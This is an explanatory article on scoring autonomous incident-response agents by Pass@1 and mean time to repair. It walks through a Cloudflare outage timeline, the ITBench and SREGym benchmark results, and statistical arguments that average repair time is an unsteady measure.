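# Pass@1 and mean time to repair as measures of autonomous incident-response agents

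## What incident-response agents do and how the two scores are computed

An incident-response agent is a language model with software tools that diagnoses failures in a running computer system and tries to resolve them. Only people used to do this work. Companies that run online services keep engineers on call around the clock, and the profession that developed around this duty is called site reliability engineering (SRE). Several firms now sell agents that do part of the work, including Amazon (AWS DevOps Agent), Microsoft (Azure SRE Agent) and Cognition, whose Devin Oncall responds to an alert first and hands it to a human when necessary.

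Researchers usually rank incident-response agents by two numbers, Pass@1 and mean time to repair (MTTR). Pass@1 is the expected share of test incidents that an agent solves in a single attempt. MTTR is the average time a fix takes. Pass@1 comes from research on code-writing models, while MTTR is much older and comes from machine maintenance.

### One incident from fault to repair

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet so that traffic can find them. On February 20, 2026, Cloudflare mistakenly stopped announcing about 1,100 of these blocks. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) gives a timeline of the outage (all times are UTC).

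On February 5, at 21:53, engineers merged a new clean-up task into the company's code. It was meant to find and delete the address blocks that customers had asked to drop. But the task's query left one value blank, and the server treated the blank as a request for every block. The error had no effect until the release went live on February 20 at 17:46. Ten minutes later the task began to run, and customers' services began to go offline. In incident response, the bad query is called the *fault*, meaning the underlying defect. The *incident* is the period in which users are affected by it, or are about to be, and someone has to respond.

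The next step is the *alert*. Cloudflare's staff got involved at 18:13, after failures appeared on one of the company's own sites. They declared an incident at 18:18 and paged the team responsible for the address system at 18:21. Software often raises the alarm first. In a shorter Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025, automated alerts fired at 08:50, three minutes after a bad configuration change (Cloudflare, 2025). *Incident Management Guide* (Crume, Cepoi and colleagues), a primer on how Google handles outages, advises engineers to tie alerts to symptoms that customers notice, since odd behavior inside a system may not hurt anyone.

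*Acknowledgement* is when someone takes up the alert and starts work. In the February incident, the paged team began debugging at 18:21. *Diagnosis* took another 25 minutes. At 18:46 an engineer identified the clean-up task, killed it and switched off its schedule.

That did not bring anything back. It only kept more address blocks from disappearing, and the *mitigation*, which means ending the harm to users, took the rest of the evening. From 19:19 some customers restored their own service through Cloudflare's dashboard. Around 20:20 engineers got 800 blocks back. The remaining 300 or so had also lost their settings on Cloudflare's servers, so engineers had to push a configuration update to every machine in the network. The update finished at 23:03, and the harm ended with it, 5 hours and 7 minutes after it began. (Tuber and Trumic put the total at 6 hours and 7 minutes, an hour more than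 their own timeline gives.)

Permanent *repair*, which removes the fault so that the incident does not return, comes last and often has no recorded time. Tuber and Trumic list changes Cloudflare intends to make, such as a stricter format for the query and a circuit breaker that halts mass withdrawals, but give no dates. Google's *Example Postmortem*, a model report on a made-up outage, has a minute-by-minute timeline for the response, but the fix for the underlying leak is marked only "done". Mitigation can restore service long before the fault is repaired. In the December outage, engineers reverted the configuration change at 09:11 and traffic was back to normal at 09:12, but the revert did not fix the coding error that the change had exposed, which had been in an old program for years.

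### What an agent reads and does

An agent that stands in for the on-call engineer uses the same evidence, called telemetry. *Metrics* are numbers tracked over time, such as the error rate or memory use. *Logs* are lines of text that programs write as they run, often with a severity label. *Traces* follow one user's request through each service that handles it and record how long each step took. Traces matter because a modern web application is often a few dozen small programs that call one another, and a defect in one tends to cause errors in another.

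Most of the test systems run on Kubernetes, open-source software that runs applications across a group of machines and restarts any parts that crash. Its basic unit is the pod, which holds one or more running programs. Engineers or agents inspect and change the system through a command-line tool called kubectl.

In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents can restart a service, scale it by running more copies, or roll it back to an earlier version. They can also reconfigure it, flip a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off without a new release), or patch the source code. To patch the code, an agent must propose the change, rebuild the service and then deploy it.

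In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) sorted the tool calls of three agents and found that 60 to 72% were kubectl commands that only read the state of the system. The agents ran about 19 to 28 of these commands before first trying to fix anything. To make repairs, Stratus, an agent built for SRE work, favored editing settings in place, while the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex more often restarted whole services.

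### How a fault-injection benchmark works

Real outages are costly and no two are quite alike, so researchers compare agents on outages they stage themselves. A benchmark is a collection of *tasks*, each consisting of a working system and one or more faults to inject into it. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) automates a typical procedure: it deploys the application, injects the fault, confirms that the right alerts fire, gives the agent access, evaluates the result and deletes everything.

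In one of SREGym's 90 tasks, the benchmark deploys a small social network and simulated users who send it traffic. An injector then gives the service that handles user accounts a wrong network port. The agent has access to the telemetry and kubectl, but receives no description of the cause. To succeed, it might trace the failing requests to the account service, notice the wrong port number and correct it. A *run* is one such attempt, which ends when the agent submits its work or reaches the time limit, 30 minutes in SREGym.

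The agent first submits a written diagnosis, which another language model grades against the known cause using nine yes-or-no questions. It submits again to signal that it has finished the mitigation. A program then inspects the live system to determine whether the injected fault is gone, users' requests succeed, and the application and cluster are healthy. The test that decides whether a run succeeded is the *check*, which papers also call an oracle or a verifier.

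In these papers, "solved" means that a run passed the benchmark's own check, and the checks differ. ITBench counts a mitigation once the alerts have cleared. Tian and colleagues require that a test for the fault's symptom return to healthy and stay there. The agent must achieve this before the benchmark automatically removes the fault, four to twelve minutes after injecting it.

### Pass@1 and the pass@k formula

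Because a language model's output can vary between runs, an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, even if the fault is identical. Researchers therefore run every task several times (three in SREGym and ten in ITBench). If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs at a task, its estimated chance of solving that task in a single run is *c*/*n*. The agent's pass@1 on the benchmark is the average of these fractions over all the tasks.

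An agent can have several pass@1 scores, one for each check. Suppose that in ten runs it gets the diagnosis right six times, the mitigation right seven times, and both right five times. Its score is then 0.60 for diagnosis, 0.70 for mitigation and 0.50 for getting both right, which Clark and colleagues call end-to-end success.

Pass@1 is the simplest member of a family. The general measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The obvious way to estimate it is to make *k* attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success, but the result swings a good deal from one trial to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's original Codex model, proposed a steadier method. Make *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k* (they used 200), count the *c*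 successes, and compute for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over the tasks. Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*, ignoring order. C(*n*−*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs that all failed, because *n*−*c* is the number of failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of *k* runs contains no success, and one minus that is the chance that it contains at least one. With *k* = 1 the formula becomes 1 − (*n*−*c*)/*n*, which is just *c*/*n*.

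If an agent succeeds in 4 of 10 runs, its pass@1 is 4/10, or 0.40. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three of those runs, and C(6, 3) = 20 of them contain only failures. The agent's score with three tries, pass@3, is therefore 1 − 20/120, or 0.83, about twice its pass@1.

Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@3 directly from the measured success rate of 0.40, as 1 − 0.60³ = 0.78, gives a biased estimate. The measured rate comes from only ten runs, so it may be above or below the agent's true success rate. These errors do not cancel when the failure rate is cubed, and the estimate is too low on average. For *k* = 1, the failure rate is not raised to a higher power, so this method and the unbiased one give the same result.

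A benchmark's score is the average of its task scores. If the benchmark adds a second task that the agent solves in all ten runs and a third that it never solves, pass@1 is the average of 0.40, 1 and 0, or 0.47, and pass@3 is the average of 0.83, 1 and 0, or 0.61. Extra tries raise the score only on the first task, where the agent's results vary.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the formula requires the *n* runs to be independent draws from the model's output. An incident-response benchmark must therefore start each run in a fresh environment, so that nothing an agent changed in one run carries over to the next.

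Why report *k* = 1 at all, when larger values look so much better? The Codex model solved 28.8% of its programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues note that one can read pass@k as the score of the best of *k* attempts, picked by an oracle that knows the tests in advance. A programmer who has tests can come close to that by generating a hundred versions of a function and keeping one that passes. An agent on call has one live system, and every attempt changes it. (A stricter relative, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* runs succeed.)

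### Mean time to repair and the choice of clock

MTTR is the sum of the repair times divided by the number of incidents counted. Cloudflare's December outage lasted 25 minutes and its February outage lasted 307 minutes, so their mean is 166 minutes.

Those durations, however, depend on when the clock starts, and the "R" in MTTR can stand for at least four words. Atlassian, which sells incident-management software, defines them in its reference page *MTBF, MTTR, MTTA, MTTF*. Mean time to *recovery* runs from the moment the service fails until it is fully working again, which took 5 hours and 7 minutes in the February incident. Mean time to *respond* leaves out the delay before anyone learns of the failure, so it starts at 18:13 and comes to 4 hours and 50 minutes. Mean time to *repair*, in the strict sense, starts only when people begin the repair work, and it includes testing. Remediation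 began at 18:46, so the repair time was 4 hours and 17 minutes.

Mean time to *resolve* includes both recovery and the work of preventing the failure from happening again. In Atlassian's example, a two-hour outage followed by two hours of preventive work gives a total of four hours. The published timeline of the February incident gives no dates for the lasting fixes, so this figure cannot be computed from it. Mean time to *acknowledge* covers only the time between the alert and the start of work.

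The clock could also start when the fault enters the system, or when an operator launches an agent. It could stop when engineers disable the faulty code, or only when users have their service back. The table shows the February incident timed in several of these ways.

| Clock starts | Clock stops when an engineer disables the faulty task (18:46) | Clock stops when all affected customers have service again (23:03) |
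|---|---|---|
| Engineers merge the faulty code (February 5, 21:53) | 14 days 20 h 53 min | 15 days 1 h 10 min |
| The faulty release goes live (17:46) | 1 h 0 min | 5 h 17 min |
| Customers first lose service (17:56) | 50 min | 5 h 7 min |
| Cloudflare staff get involved (18:13) | 33 min | 4 h 50 min |
| The responsible team receives its page (18:21) | 25 min | 4 h 42 min |

The last row most closely matches an agent's launch, since a page would normally trigger the agent. Depending on the row, the repair time for this one incident ranges from 25 minutes to 15 days. The end of an incident can also be divided into finer stages. In Google's fictional outage, engineers mitigate the harm after 42 minutes, the outage ends after 66, and the incident formally closes after 96, because closing it requires half an hour of normal service.

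Benchmarks also differ in when they start the clock. Tian and colleagues start it when the benchmark injects the fault and stop it at the first verified repair, so their figure includes the time an agent takes to notice the fault. A benchmark that starts both the agent and the clock after alerts fire leaves that time out. ITBench reports a "mean time to repair", but it checks whether the alerts have cleared, so the figure is a time to mitigation. Clark and colleagues call their own measure "time to mitigate".

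Failed runs have no repair time, and studies handle them differently. Jha and colleagues calculate MTTR over successful runs only. Tian and colleagues count only the faults that the agent repaired, and they report the median instead of the mean. Clark and colleagues include runs that time out and count each as 1,800 seconds, the time limit. This convention is called a *timeout cap*. Suppose the agent with 4 successes in 10 runs takes 300 seconds on average when it succeeds and times out in the other six runs. Its MTTR is 300 seconds over successful runs only, but (4 × 300 + 6 × 1,800) / 10 = 1,200 seconds with the cap.

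### The records that companies keep

Companies were tracking repair times long before anyone tested an agent, and their figures come from a different process. GitLab, which hosts software projects, defines its measure unusually precisely in *Incident Metrics*, a page in its public handbook. The clock starts when customers first feel the impact and stops when someone has mitigated it. If nobody recorded the start, GitLab uses the time when staff declared the incident. Its MTTR is a median rather than a mean, taken over a rolling 30-day window, and the target is under 30 minutes. GitLab also aims to mitigate more than 80% of incidents in its two most severe classes within 30 minutes.

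Other organizations divide the time differently. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, lists mean time to recovery and mean time to mitigation as separate statistics. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* measures time to detect from when customers can first see the problem, even if the company's own monitoring missed it. Someone has to record all these times. The *Postmortem Template* from PagerDuty, which sells on-call alerting software, calls for the times of the contributing factor's start, the page and each significant action, with links to supporting logs.

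Benchmark software can record which fault was injected and the second it was injected, whereas people at a company often reconstruct the start of an incident afterwards. A benchmark run that times out counts as a failure, but a company has to keep working until its service is restored, so a hard incident is recorded as a long repair time. Company records also have no exact equivalent of pass@1. A company can count how many incidents an agent resolved without help, but it can't repeat an incident to measure how often the same agent would resolve it.

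## The case for scoring single-attempt success and repair time

People who run online services want incidents resolved reliably and quickly. Pass@1 estimates how often an agent will resolve an incident in a single attempt, and mean time to repair estimates how long users will have to wait. Companies that sell incident-response agents already advertise in these terms. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leads with two benchmark results: Cognition's agent solved every task and had the fastest time to mitigation.

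An operator can also combine the two numbers. Suppose an agent ends a share *p* of incidents by itself, taking *a* minutes on average. In the others it works until a time limit of *c* minutes and then hands over to an engineer, who needs another *h* minutes. The average time that users go without service is then

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (*c* + *h*)

Consider an agent that has a pass@1 of 0.6 and takes 10 minutes when it succeeds. When it fails, it uses its full 30-minute time limit, and an engineer then needs an hour to fix the incident. The average repair time is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 42 minutes, against 60 if the engineer had handled every incident from the start. Raising pass@1 to 0.7 would cut the average to 34 minutes, while halving the agent's repair time would only cut it to 39. If pass@1 were below 0.375, users would be better off without the agent, because its failures would waste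 more time than its successes saved.

The formula holds only if a failed attempt leaves the system no worse than the agent found it and the test incidents resemble real ones. Under those conditions, pass@1 and mean time to repair are enough to decide whether an agent is worth putting on call.

### ITBench and the alert as a check

ITBench, which appeared in February 2025, established this way of scoring agents. Jha and colleagues, most of them at IBM, measured mitigation only by pass@1 and mean time to repair. They studied 105 incidents in IBM's online products and recreated some of the patterns as 21 test faults, including a memory leak, a corrupt software image and a broken network connection. The 42 SRE tasks present each fault twice, once with traces and once without, because only about a fifth of real applications record traces.

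One of the original incidents illustrates what the benchmark's check represents. IBM's engineers were shrinking a database cluster to save money when someone removed healthy machines by mistake. Seven services that depended on the database began returning errors, and each set off a high-error-rate alert, which fires when more than 1% of requests have failed over the last ten minutes. Customers noticed the errors, and the incident lasted three hours, including the hour before anyone detected it.

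ITBench raises alerts of the same kind, and a run counts as a successful mitigation if they clear. A program can test for that without any human judgment, and the condition has a direct link to users, whose failed requests set off the alert. (An alert can also clear while the fault is still there, so the link is not perfect.)

Jha and colleagues put four language models into the same agent and ran each model ten times on every task, for 420 runs per model. GPT-4o did best and mitigated 11.43%, or 48 runs. Llama 3.3 70B managed 3.33%, and IBM's own small Granite model succeeded once. GPT-4o's results by difficulty were:

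| Difficulty | Tasks | Runs | Successful mitigations | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 100 | 21 | 21% |
| Medium | 22 | 220 | 27 | 12.27% |
| Hard | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The difficulty ratings do not depend on how the agents performed. Jha and colleagues calculated each task's complexity as the cube root of the product of three numbers: the steps the fault takes to spread to the alert, the steps needed to fix it, and the technologies involved. A memory leak that spreads through eight steps, needs six to fix and involves three programming languages has a complexity of about 5.2. A crashed pod that spreads through one step, needs one to fix and involves two languages has a complexity of about 1.3.

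Pass@1 fell as this independent rating rose, and it also fell when the agent had less information. GPT-4o mitigated only 2.86% of the runs without traces, which implies that it mitigated 20% of the runs with them. Both drops count in favor of pass@1, because a measure of skill at incident response should behave this way and a noisy or arbitrary one probably would not.

Readers may come across two headline figures for ITBench. In the abstract of the 2025 preprint, Jha and colleagues report that agents resolved 13.8% of SRE scenarios, but this is GPT-4o's score for diagnosis. In the version published at a machine-learning conference that July, they give 11.4%, the score for mitigation.

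### Why one attempt and not the best of several

Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, can rank agents in the wrong order. If agent A solves half the tasks every time and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 40% chance on every task, their pass@1 scores are 0.50 and 0.40. With three attempts, A still scores 0.50, but B scores 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78. Pass@3 ranks B first, even though B would leave 60 of every 100 incidents unresolved on call, compared with 50 for A.

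A production system can't be reset between attempts, so a second responder has to start from whatever state the first one left it in. In IBM's database incident, the engineers could not undo the deletion of the machines or their storage volumes, and their plan for restoring the service included accepting the loss of some data.

Pass@1 is still the right measure when an operator runs ten agents at once and keeps the best diagnosis, which is possible because reading telemetry doesn't alter the system. Someone has to choose among the ten diagnoses without knowing the answer, and the operator then acts on that choice. The score should therefore be how often the chosen diagnosis is right, which is the pass@1 of the ten agents and the selector counted as one responder. Pass@10 would give the same figure only if the selector never overlooked a correct diagnosis.

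Pass@k is still useful to developers. If an agent's pass@10 is far above its pass@1, it can find the fix but not reliably, which is a different weakness from never finding it. But pass@1 is more relevant to an operator deciding whether to put the agent on call.

### SREGym and end-to-end success

ITBench tested four models inside one agent. Clark and colleagues wanted to compare agents as well, and in May 2026 they released SREGym, which lets an agent work in any way as long as it submits its results at the end. This matters for a fair comparison because an older benchmark, AIOpsLab, passes every action through its own control loop, so developers must first adapt agents that work differently.

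SREGym's mitigation check, like ITBench's alerts, is based on what users experience. One task injects two faults at once. A scheduling error, which users never see, keeps a monitoring program from starting, and a wrong network port breaks users' requests. The task tests whether the agent prioritizes the port error.

Diagnosis is harder to check by machine, because an agent describes the cause in its own words. Some earlier benchmarks required an exact match with a label, and Clark and colleagues found that agents often lost points for correct answers that were worded differently. SREGym's language-model judge instead passes any diagnosis that meets at least seven of its nine criteria. To test this judge, a human expert independently graded 100 of the same diagnoses, and the two agreed on 95%.

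Clark and colleagues ran four combinations of agent and model three times on each of the 90 tasks, or 270 runs per combination. These are the success rates when they added no unrelated disturbances to the system:

| Agent | Model | Diagnosis | Mitigation | Both in the same run (end-to-end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Stratus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
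| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Stratus | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

Mitigation success ranges from 40.4% to 78.5%, and the best end-to-end result is 60.7%. The table leaves out repair time, on which the agents also differ. Codex mitigated fewer failures than Claude Code but took about half as long on average.

End-to-end success requires a single run to pass both the diagnosis and mitigation checks, so its rate can't be higher than the lower of those two rates. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 mitigated the failure in 212 of its 270 runs but gave a wrong diagnosis in 64 of those, leaving 148 end-to-end successes, or 54.8% of all runs.

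Clark and colleagues describe two ways an agent can fix a failure it has misdiagnosed. The agent may recognize a familiar symptom and apply the usual remedy, which happens to work even though the agent has the wrong cause. Or it may see that the failure persists, drop its first explanation and find a better one. An agent that corrects itself this way still fails end to end, because it had to submit its diagnosis before starting the repair.

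It is debatable whether the stricter score is the better headline figure. Users get their service back whether or not the diagnosis is right, but the engineers who must later fix the fault permanently need to know what it was, and a wrong diagnosis sends them looking in the wrong place. The choice of score also affects the ranking, since Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 is the best of the four at mitigation and Claude Code is the best end to end. A vendor who quotes "pass@1" without naming the check could truthfully rank either one first.

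Clark and colleagues regard a high score as necessary but not sufficient evidence that an agent is safe to use in production, partly because their largest test application has 40 services and the biggest companies run thousands. On this view, pass@1 is mainly useful for ruling agents out, since an operator has little reason to try an agent on a large system if it cannot fix a known fault in a small one.

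### Results since the launch of SREGym

Agents have improved since then. The fullest results come from SREGym-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark with 21 faults, on which Devin Oncall reached 100% end-to-end success in October 2026. Rachleff and colleagues plot speed against performance for Devin Oncall, Claude Code, Codex and an agent called CloudThinker. If several agents reach 100%, pass@1 can no longer separate them but repair time still can, which is another reason to report both.

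Rachleff and colleagues also report that Devin Oncall handled 50% of production incidents from start to finish on its own at AngelList, one of Cognition's customers. This is about as close as a company can get to measuring pass@1, but it doesn't retest the benchmark's 100%, because AngelList's incidents are different and a company may have reasons to keep a person involved even when the agent could have finished alone.

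Su, Pial and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, tested a much simpler approach on the same 21 faults, without a language-model agent. Their program collects evidence from the cluster and passes it to Jev, a system that answers questions by choosing from a list of options. Jev picks a likely cause and the observations that support it, and the program turns them into a report. In the test, 80 of its 105 diagnoses (76.2%) passed, and the median time was 14.6 seconds. The program makes no repairs, so it has no score for mitigation or end-to-end success.

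*ITBench-AA* (2026), by IBM and the independent AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, also measures only diagnosis, despite sharing ITBench's name. The model receives a snapshot of an incident, with the alerts, logs, traces and other data recorded at the time, and has to list the components that caused the failure. It has no access to a running system. There are 59 tasks, and each model attempts every task three times.

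A model that misses any true cause scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its listed causes that are correct, so listing the only true cause and a component that was not at fault scores 0.5. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated for longer often lost points by listing too many causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%.

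Claude Opus 4.7 led at the launch in May 2026 with 47%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' running results page, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. None of these models repaired anything, and the time per task listed on the page is not a repair time, because Artificial Analysis calculates it from how much text a model writes and how fast.

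The scores of 11.43% in early 2025, 60.7% in May 2026 and 100% in October do not form a trend, because the faults and the software around the model differ each time. The benchmarks also define success differently: the alerts cleared in ITBench, a diagnosis and a repair both passed in SREGym, and a list of components was correct in ITBench-AA. Pass@1 allows comparison between agents that face the same tasks and the same check. Artificial Analysis also runs every model in the same agent software, so a gap between two models there is hard to attribute to anything but the models.

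### How many fixes fit into one attempt

The 1 in "pass@1" refers to one run, during which the agent can change the system more than once. It can apply a fix, see that the failure persists and try another. SREGym checks the state of the system only when the agent submits its work.

Clark and colleagues counted these attempts for Stratus. With Sonnet 4.6 and no added disturbances, Stratus averaged 1.88 mitigation attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.82 after a wrong one. Only the last attempt in a run can have worked, so on average at least 2.8 attempts per run failed after a wrong diagnosis. The agent also did more checking in those runs, using 66 read-only commands during mitigation, compared with 17 when the diagnosis was correct.

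The extra attempts seem to help. After a wrong diagnosis, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 still mitigated the failure 62% of the time. With the weaker Kimi K2.5, it did so 22% of the time, and it averaged 1.90 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, barely more than the 1.79 after a correct one. Part of the gap in mitigation rates must come from the quality of the fixes rather than their number. Even so, a good deal of what pass@1 measures here is the ability to notice a failed fix and recover from it.

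ITBench allows this too. Its agent has one tool for rechecking alerts and another for waiting. Jha and colleagues included the waiting tool because an alert can clear briefly and then return. If the alert is still active, the agent can act again before it declares the task finished.

These retries all happen on one system, unlike the *k* attempts in pass@k. The agent applies each new fix to the system as the last one left it, although Stratus is built to undo failed changes first. The agent also has to work out for itself whether the fix succeeded. SREGym gives it no feedback even on whether its diagnosis was right.

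A supporter of pass@1 can fairly say that engineers also work by trial and error. IBM's engineers brought their database back this way, and the repair would still count as a success even though their first idea did not work. On this view, an incident is the natural unit to score, since users care about whether the service comes back and how soon. The repair time includes the time spent on failed fixes.

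Repair time does not capture the effect of failed fixes on the rest of the system. Suppose one agent reads logs for ten minutes and then corrects a single setting. Another restarts three healthy services, changes a memory limit that was fine, and corrects the same setting after ten minutes. If both systems pass the final check, the two agents get the same pass@1 and the same repair time. A count of attempts per run, like the one Clark and colleagues published for Stratus, would distinguish them.

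## The case against average repair time

Besides hiding the side effects of failed fixes, average repair time is an unreliable sign of how well a company responds to incidents. Incidents differ so much in length that a company's MTTR can rise or fall sharply when its response hasn't changed, and can stay the same when its response has improved. Engineers made this argument before there were any agents to rank, and they still do. In a podcast that Google (2026) recorded at SREcon Americas, a conference for reliability engineers, the reliability engineer Clint Byrum said that Štěpán Davidovič had killed MTTR, "and yet the zombie rises again". Colette Alexander of the Resilience in Software Foundation was upset that a keynote had brought it back.

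### A real improvement that MTTR misses

In 2021, Davidovič, an engineer at Google, asked whether a company would see an improvement in its MTTR if it bought a product that shortened every one of its incidents.

To find out, he took incident durations from three companies and ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which means repeating a random draw many times and counting the outcomes. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, and Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, both describe the procedure:

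1. Split a company's incidents at random into two groups.
2. Shorten every incident in one group by 10%, as if the product had worked each time.
3. Subtract the mean duration of the shortened group from the mean of the other. A positive result looks like an improvement.
4. Repeat with new random groups and count how often the improvement shows.

Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results, and Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, gives the number of incidents at each company:

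| Company | Incidents in 2019 | Trials in which MTTR got worse | Trials in which MTTR fell by at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 609 | 20% | 64% |

The product worked in every trial, yet at two of the companies MTTR rose in about 40% of trials. Davidovič had been prepared to accept misleading results by chance in 10% of trials.

Davidovič also ran the simulation without the second step, so that the two groups differed only by chance. MTTR still often became much shorter or much longer. According to Benninghoff, the median and the 95th percentile did not work well either. Davidovič allowed that MTTR can be informative when there is a great deal of data, as with the hard-disk failures that the storage company Backblaze records, or when the change is very large, such as an 80% cut.

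Courtney Nash, who runs the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), repeated the experiment on more companies. VOID is a collection of public incident reports that held almost 10,000 entries from 613 organizations by late 2022. The new simulation used about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies and again shortened one group's incidents by 10%. In a third of the trials, MTTR was longer for the group with the shortened incidents. The result was clearer for one company with thousands of incidents, but Nash points out in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* that even this company's MTTR was sometimes wrong, and that no company wants thousands of incidents just to get a more reliable average.

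Nash's replication used Davidovič's method, so it shows that the problem is common among companies but does not test the method. Both simulations shorten every incident by the same proportion, whereas a real product might greatly shorten a few incidents and leave most unchanged.

### Why the average is so unsteady

Most incidents are short and a few are extremely long. In the VOID's 2021 data, companies resolved 53% of incidents within two hours, according to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, and the rest formed a long tail. At the far end, an incident at the video company Wistia lasted 116 hours. It counted toward that quarter's average even though Nash found that the company had been updating some logs and wasn't very worried about it.

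A common model for such data is the *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of those logarithms, σ, controls how long the tail is. For example, if σ = 1.5 and the median incident lasts one hour, the mean is 60 × e^(σ²/2), or 185 minutes, and 77% of incidents are shorter than the mean. The longest tenth of incidents accounts for 59% of all repair time, and the longest hundredth for 20%. A company with a hundred incidents a year can therefore expect the longest one to contribute about a fifth of its MTTR.

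How many incidents would it take to detect a real change? The answer depends on the *coefficient of variation* (CV), which is the standard deviation of the durations divided by their mean. For log-normal durations,

CV = √(e^(σ²) − 1)

which is about 2.9 when σ is 1.5. The usual formula for comparing two averages is

incidents per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × CV² / *d*²

where *d* is the proportional change to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a change that is really there. With *d* = 0.1, the formula gives roughly 13,000 incidents before the change and as many after it. (It treats both groups as equally spread out. Allowing for the slightly narrower spread of the shortened group brings the figure down to about 12,000.) At a hundred incidents a year, the comparison would take more than two and a half centuries.

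Real companies may have a shorter tail than this. At Davidovič's Company B, the median incident lasted 67 minutes and the 95th percentile was 528, which implies a σ of about 1.25 and a CV of about 1.9. Detecting a 10% change there would take about 6,000 incidents per group. The company had 103 incidents in 2019, or about 51 per group. With groups that small, the difference between the two means has a standard error of nearly 40% of the mean, so a 10% improvement is about a quarter of a standard error. Chance should then make MTTR look worse despite the improvement in about 40% of trials, which is what Davidovič found.

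The tail could also be heavier than log-normal. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) uses made-up data from a power-law distribution, in which extreme values are even more common. Each "month" has 25 incidents, and the true mean is always 15 minutes. In the first year, MTTR starts below 5 minutes, jumps to about 12 in the third month, improves steadily until the eighth and then gets much worse in the twelfth. A manager could easily come up with a reason for each of these movements, even though the underlying distribution never changed. This distribution has infinite variance, so the sample-size formula can't be used for it. However, the post offers no evidence that real incidents follow a power law, and Benninghoff finds that the log-normal closely fits incident durations.

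### Typical incidents and the ones customers remember

Benninghoff agrees that companies should drop MTTR but thinks it is a mistake to give up on durations. Benninghoff proposes using the *geometric mean* instead, which averages the logarithms of the durations and converts the result back into minutes. A few very long incidents affect it much less than they affect the ordinary mean.

Benninghoff simulated this with log-normal incidents like Company B's. A 10% cut was statistically detectable in only about 9% of trials with 100 incidents per group, 47% with 1,000, 76% with 2,000 and 96% with 4,000. No single company is likely to have that many incidents, but 80 companies with about a hundred each could supply them within a year. When Benninghoff halved the durations instead, 100 incidents per group were enough to detect the change in 97% of trials, so one company could confirm an improvement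 of that size with two years of records.

The geometric mean is steadier because it gives less weight to long outages, but those are the outages in which users lose the most time. Cutting a ten-hour outage to five hours lowers the geometric mean by the same amount as cutting a two-minute outage to one minute. In *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects to trimmed averages for a similar reason, arguing that the long tail dominates what customers experience and that a measure without it leaves out the most important part.

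His argument rests on the *inspection paradox*. A company counts each outage once, but a ten-hour outage catches far more customers than a ten-minute one, so the average customer's outage is longer than the company's average outage. In Brooker's example, the median recovery takes 30 minutes and one recovery in a hundred takes more than ten hours. With log-normal durations the MTTR is just over an hour, while customers experience an average of about six hours. The six hours are the full length of the outage that a customer runs into. A customer who arrives at a random point during it still has half of it to wait, on average, which Brooker expresses as

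average wait = E[*X*²] / (2 × E[*X*])

where *X* is the length of an outage and E means the average over outages. In the example this comes to about three hours.

The ordinary mean is a noisy estimate of the total time without service divided by the number of incidents, which is an important quantity. The geometric mean is a more reliable estimate, but of a less important quantity. A company with a hundred incidents a year may have no average that is both steady and close to what its customers experience.

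### What critics would measure instead

Duration is also a poor guide to how bad an incident was. Nash compared duration with severity for about 7,000 incidents and found no correlation, except a tiny one at two companies. Most of the severity ratings came from companies' own public status pages, and if companies rate incidents inconsistently, that could hide a real link. But it is hard to dispute Alexander's point in the Google podcast that most companies have had one incident that dragged on for weeks and hardly mattered, and another that did serious damage in ten minutes.

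One alternative is the *service level objective*, a target for how well a service should work for its users, such as the share of requests that must succeed in a month. A company that tracks how far it falls short of the target accounts for how long outages last, how much of the service they affect, and how often they happen. MTTR doesn't measure how often outages happen, so it improves even when a company doubles its number of incidents by adding short ones.

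Nash also recommends tracking how much coordination an incident requires, including how many people, teams and chat channels are involved and whether executives had to step in. Nash suggests counting how many engineers read the write-ups afterwards and studying *near misses*, where someone notices a problem before it hurts users, but admits that it may be just as hard to agree on what a near miss is as on when an incident started. Nash believes that companies which collect this information do better, but there is no proof yet.

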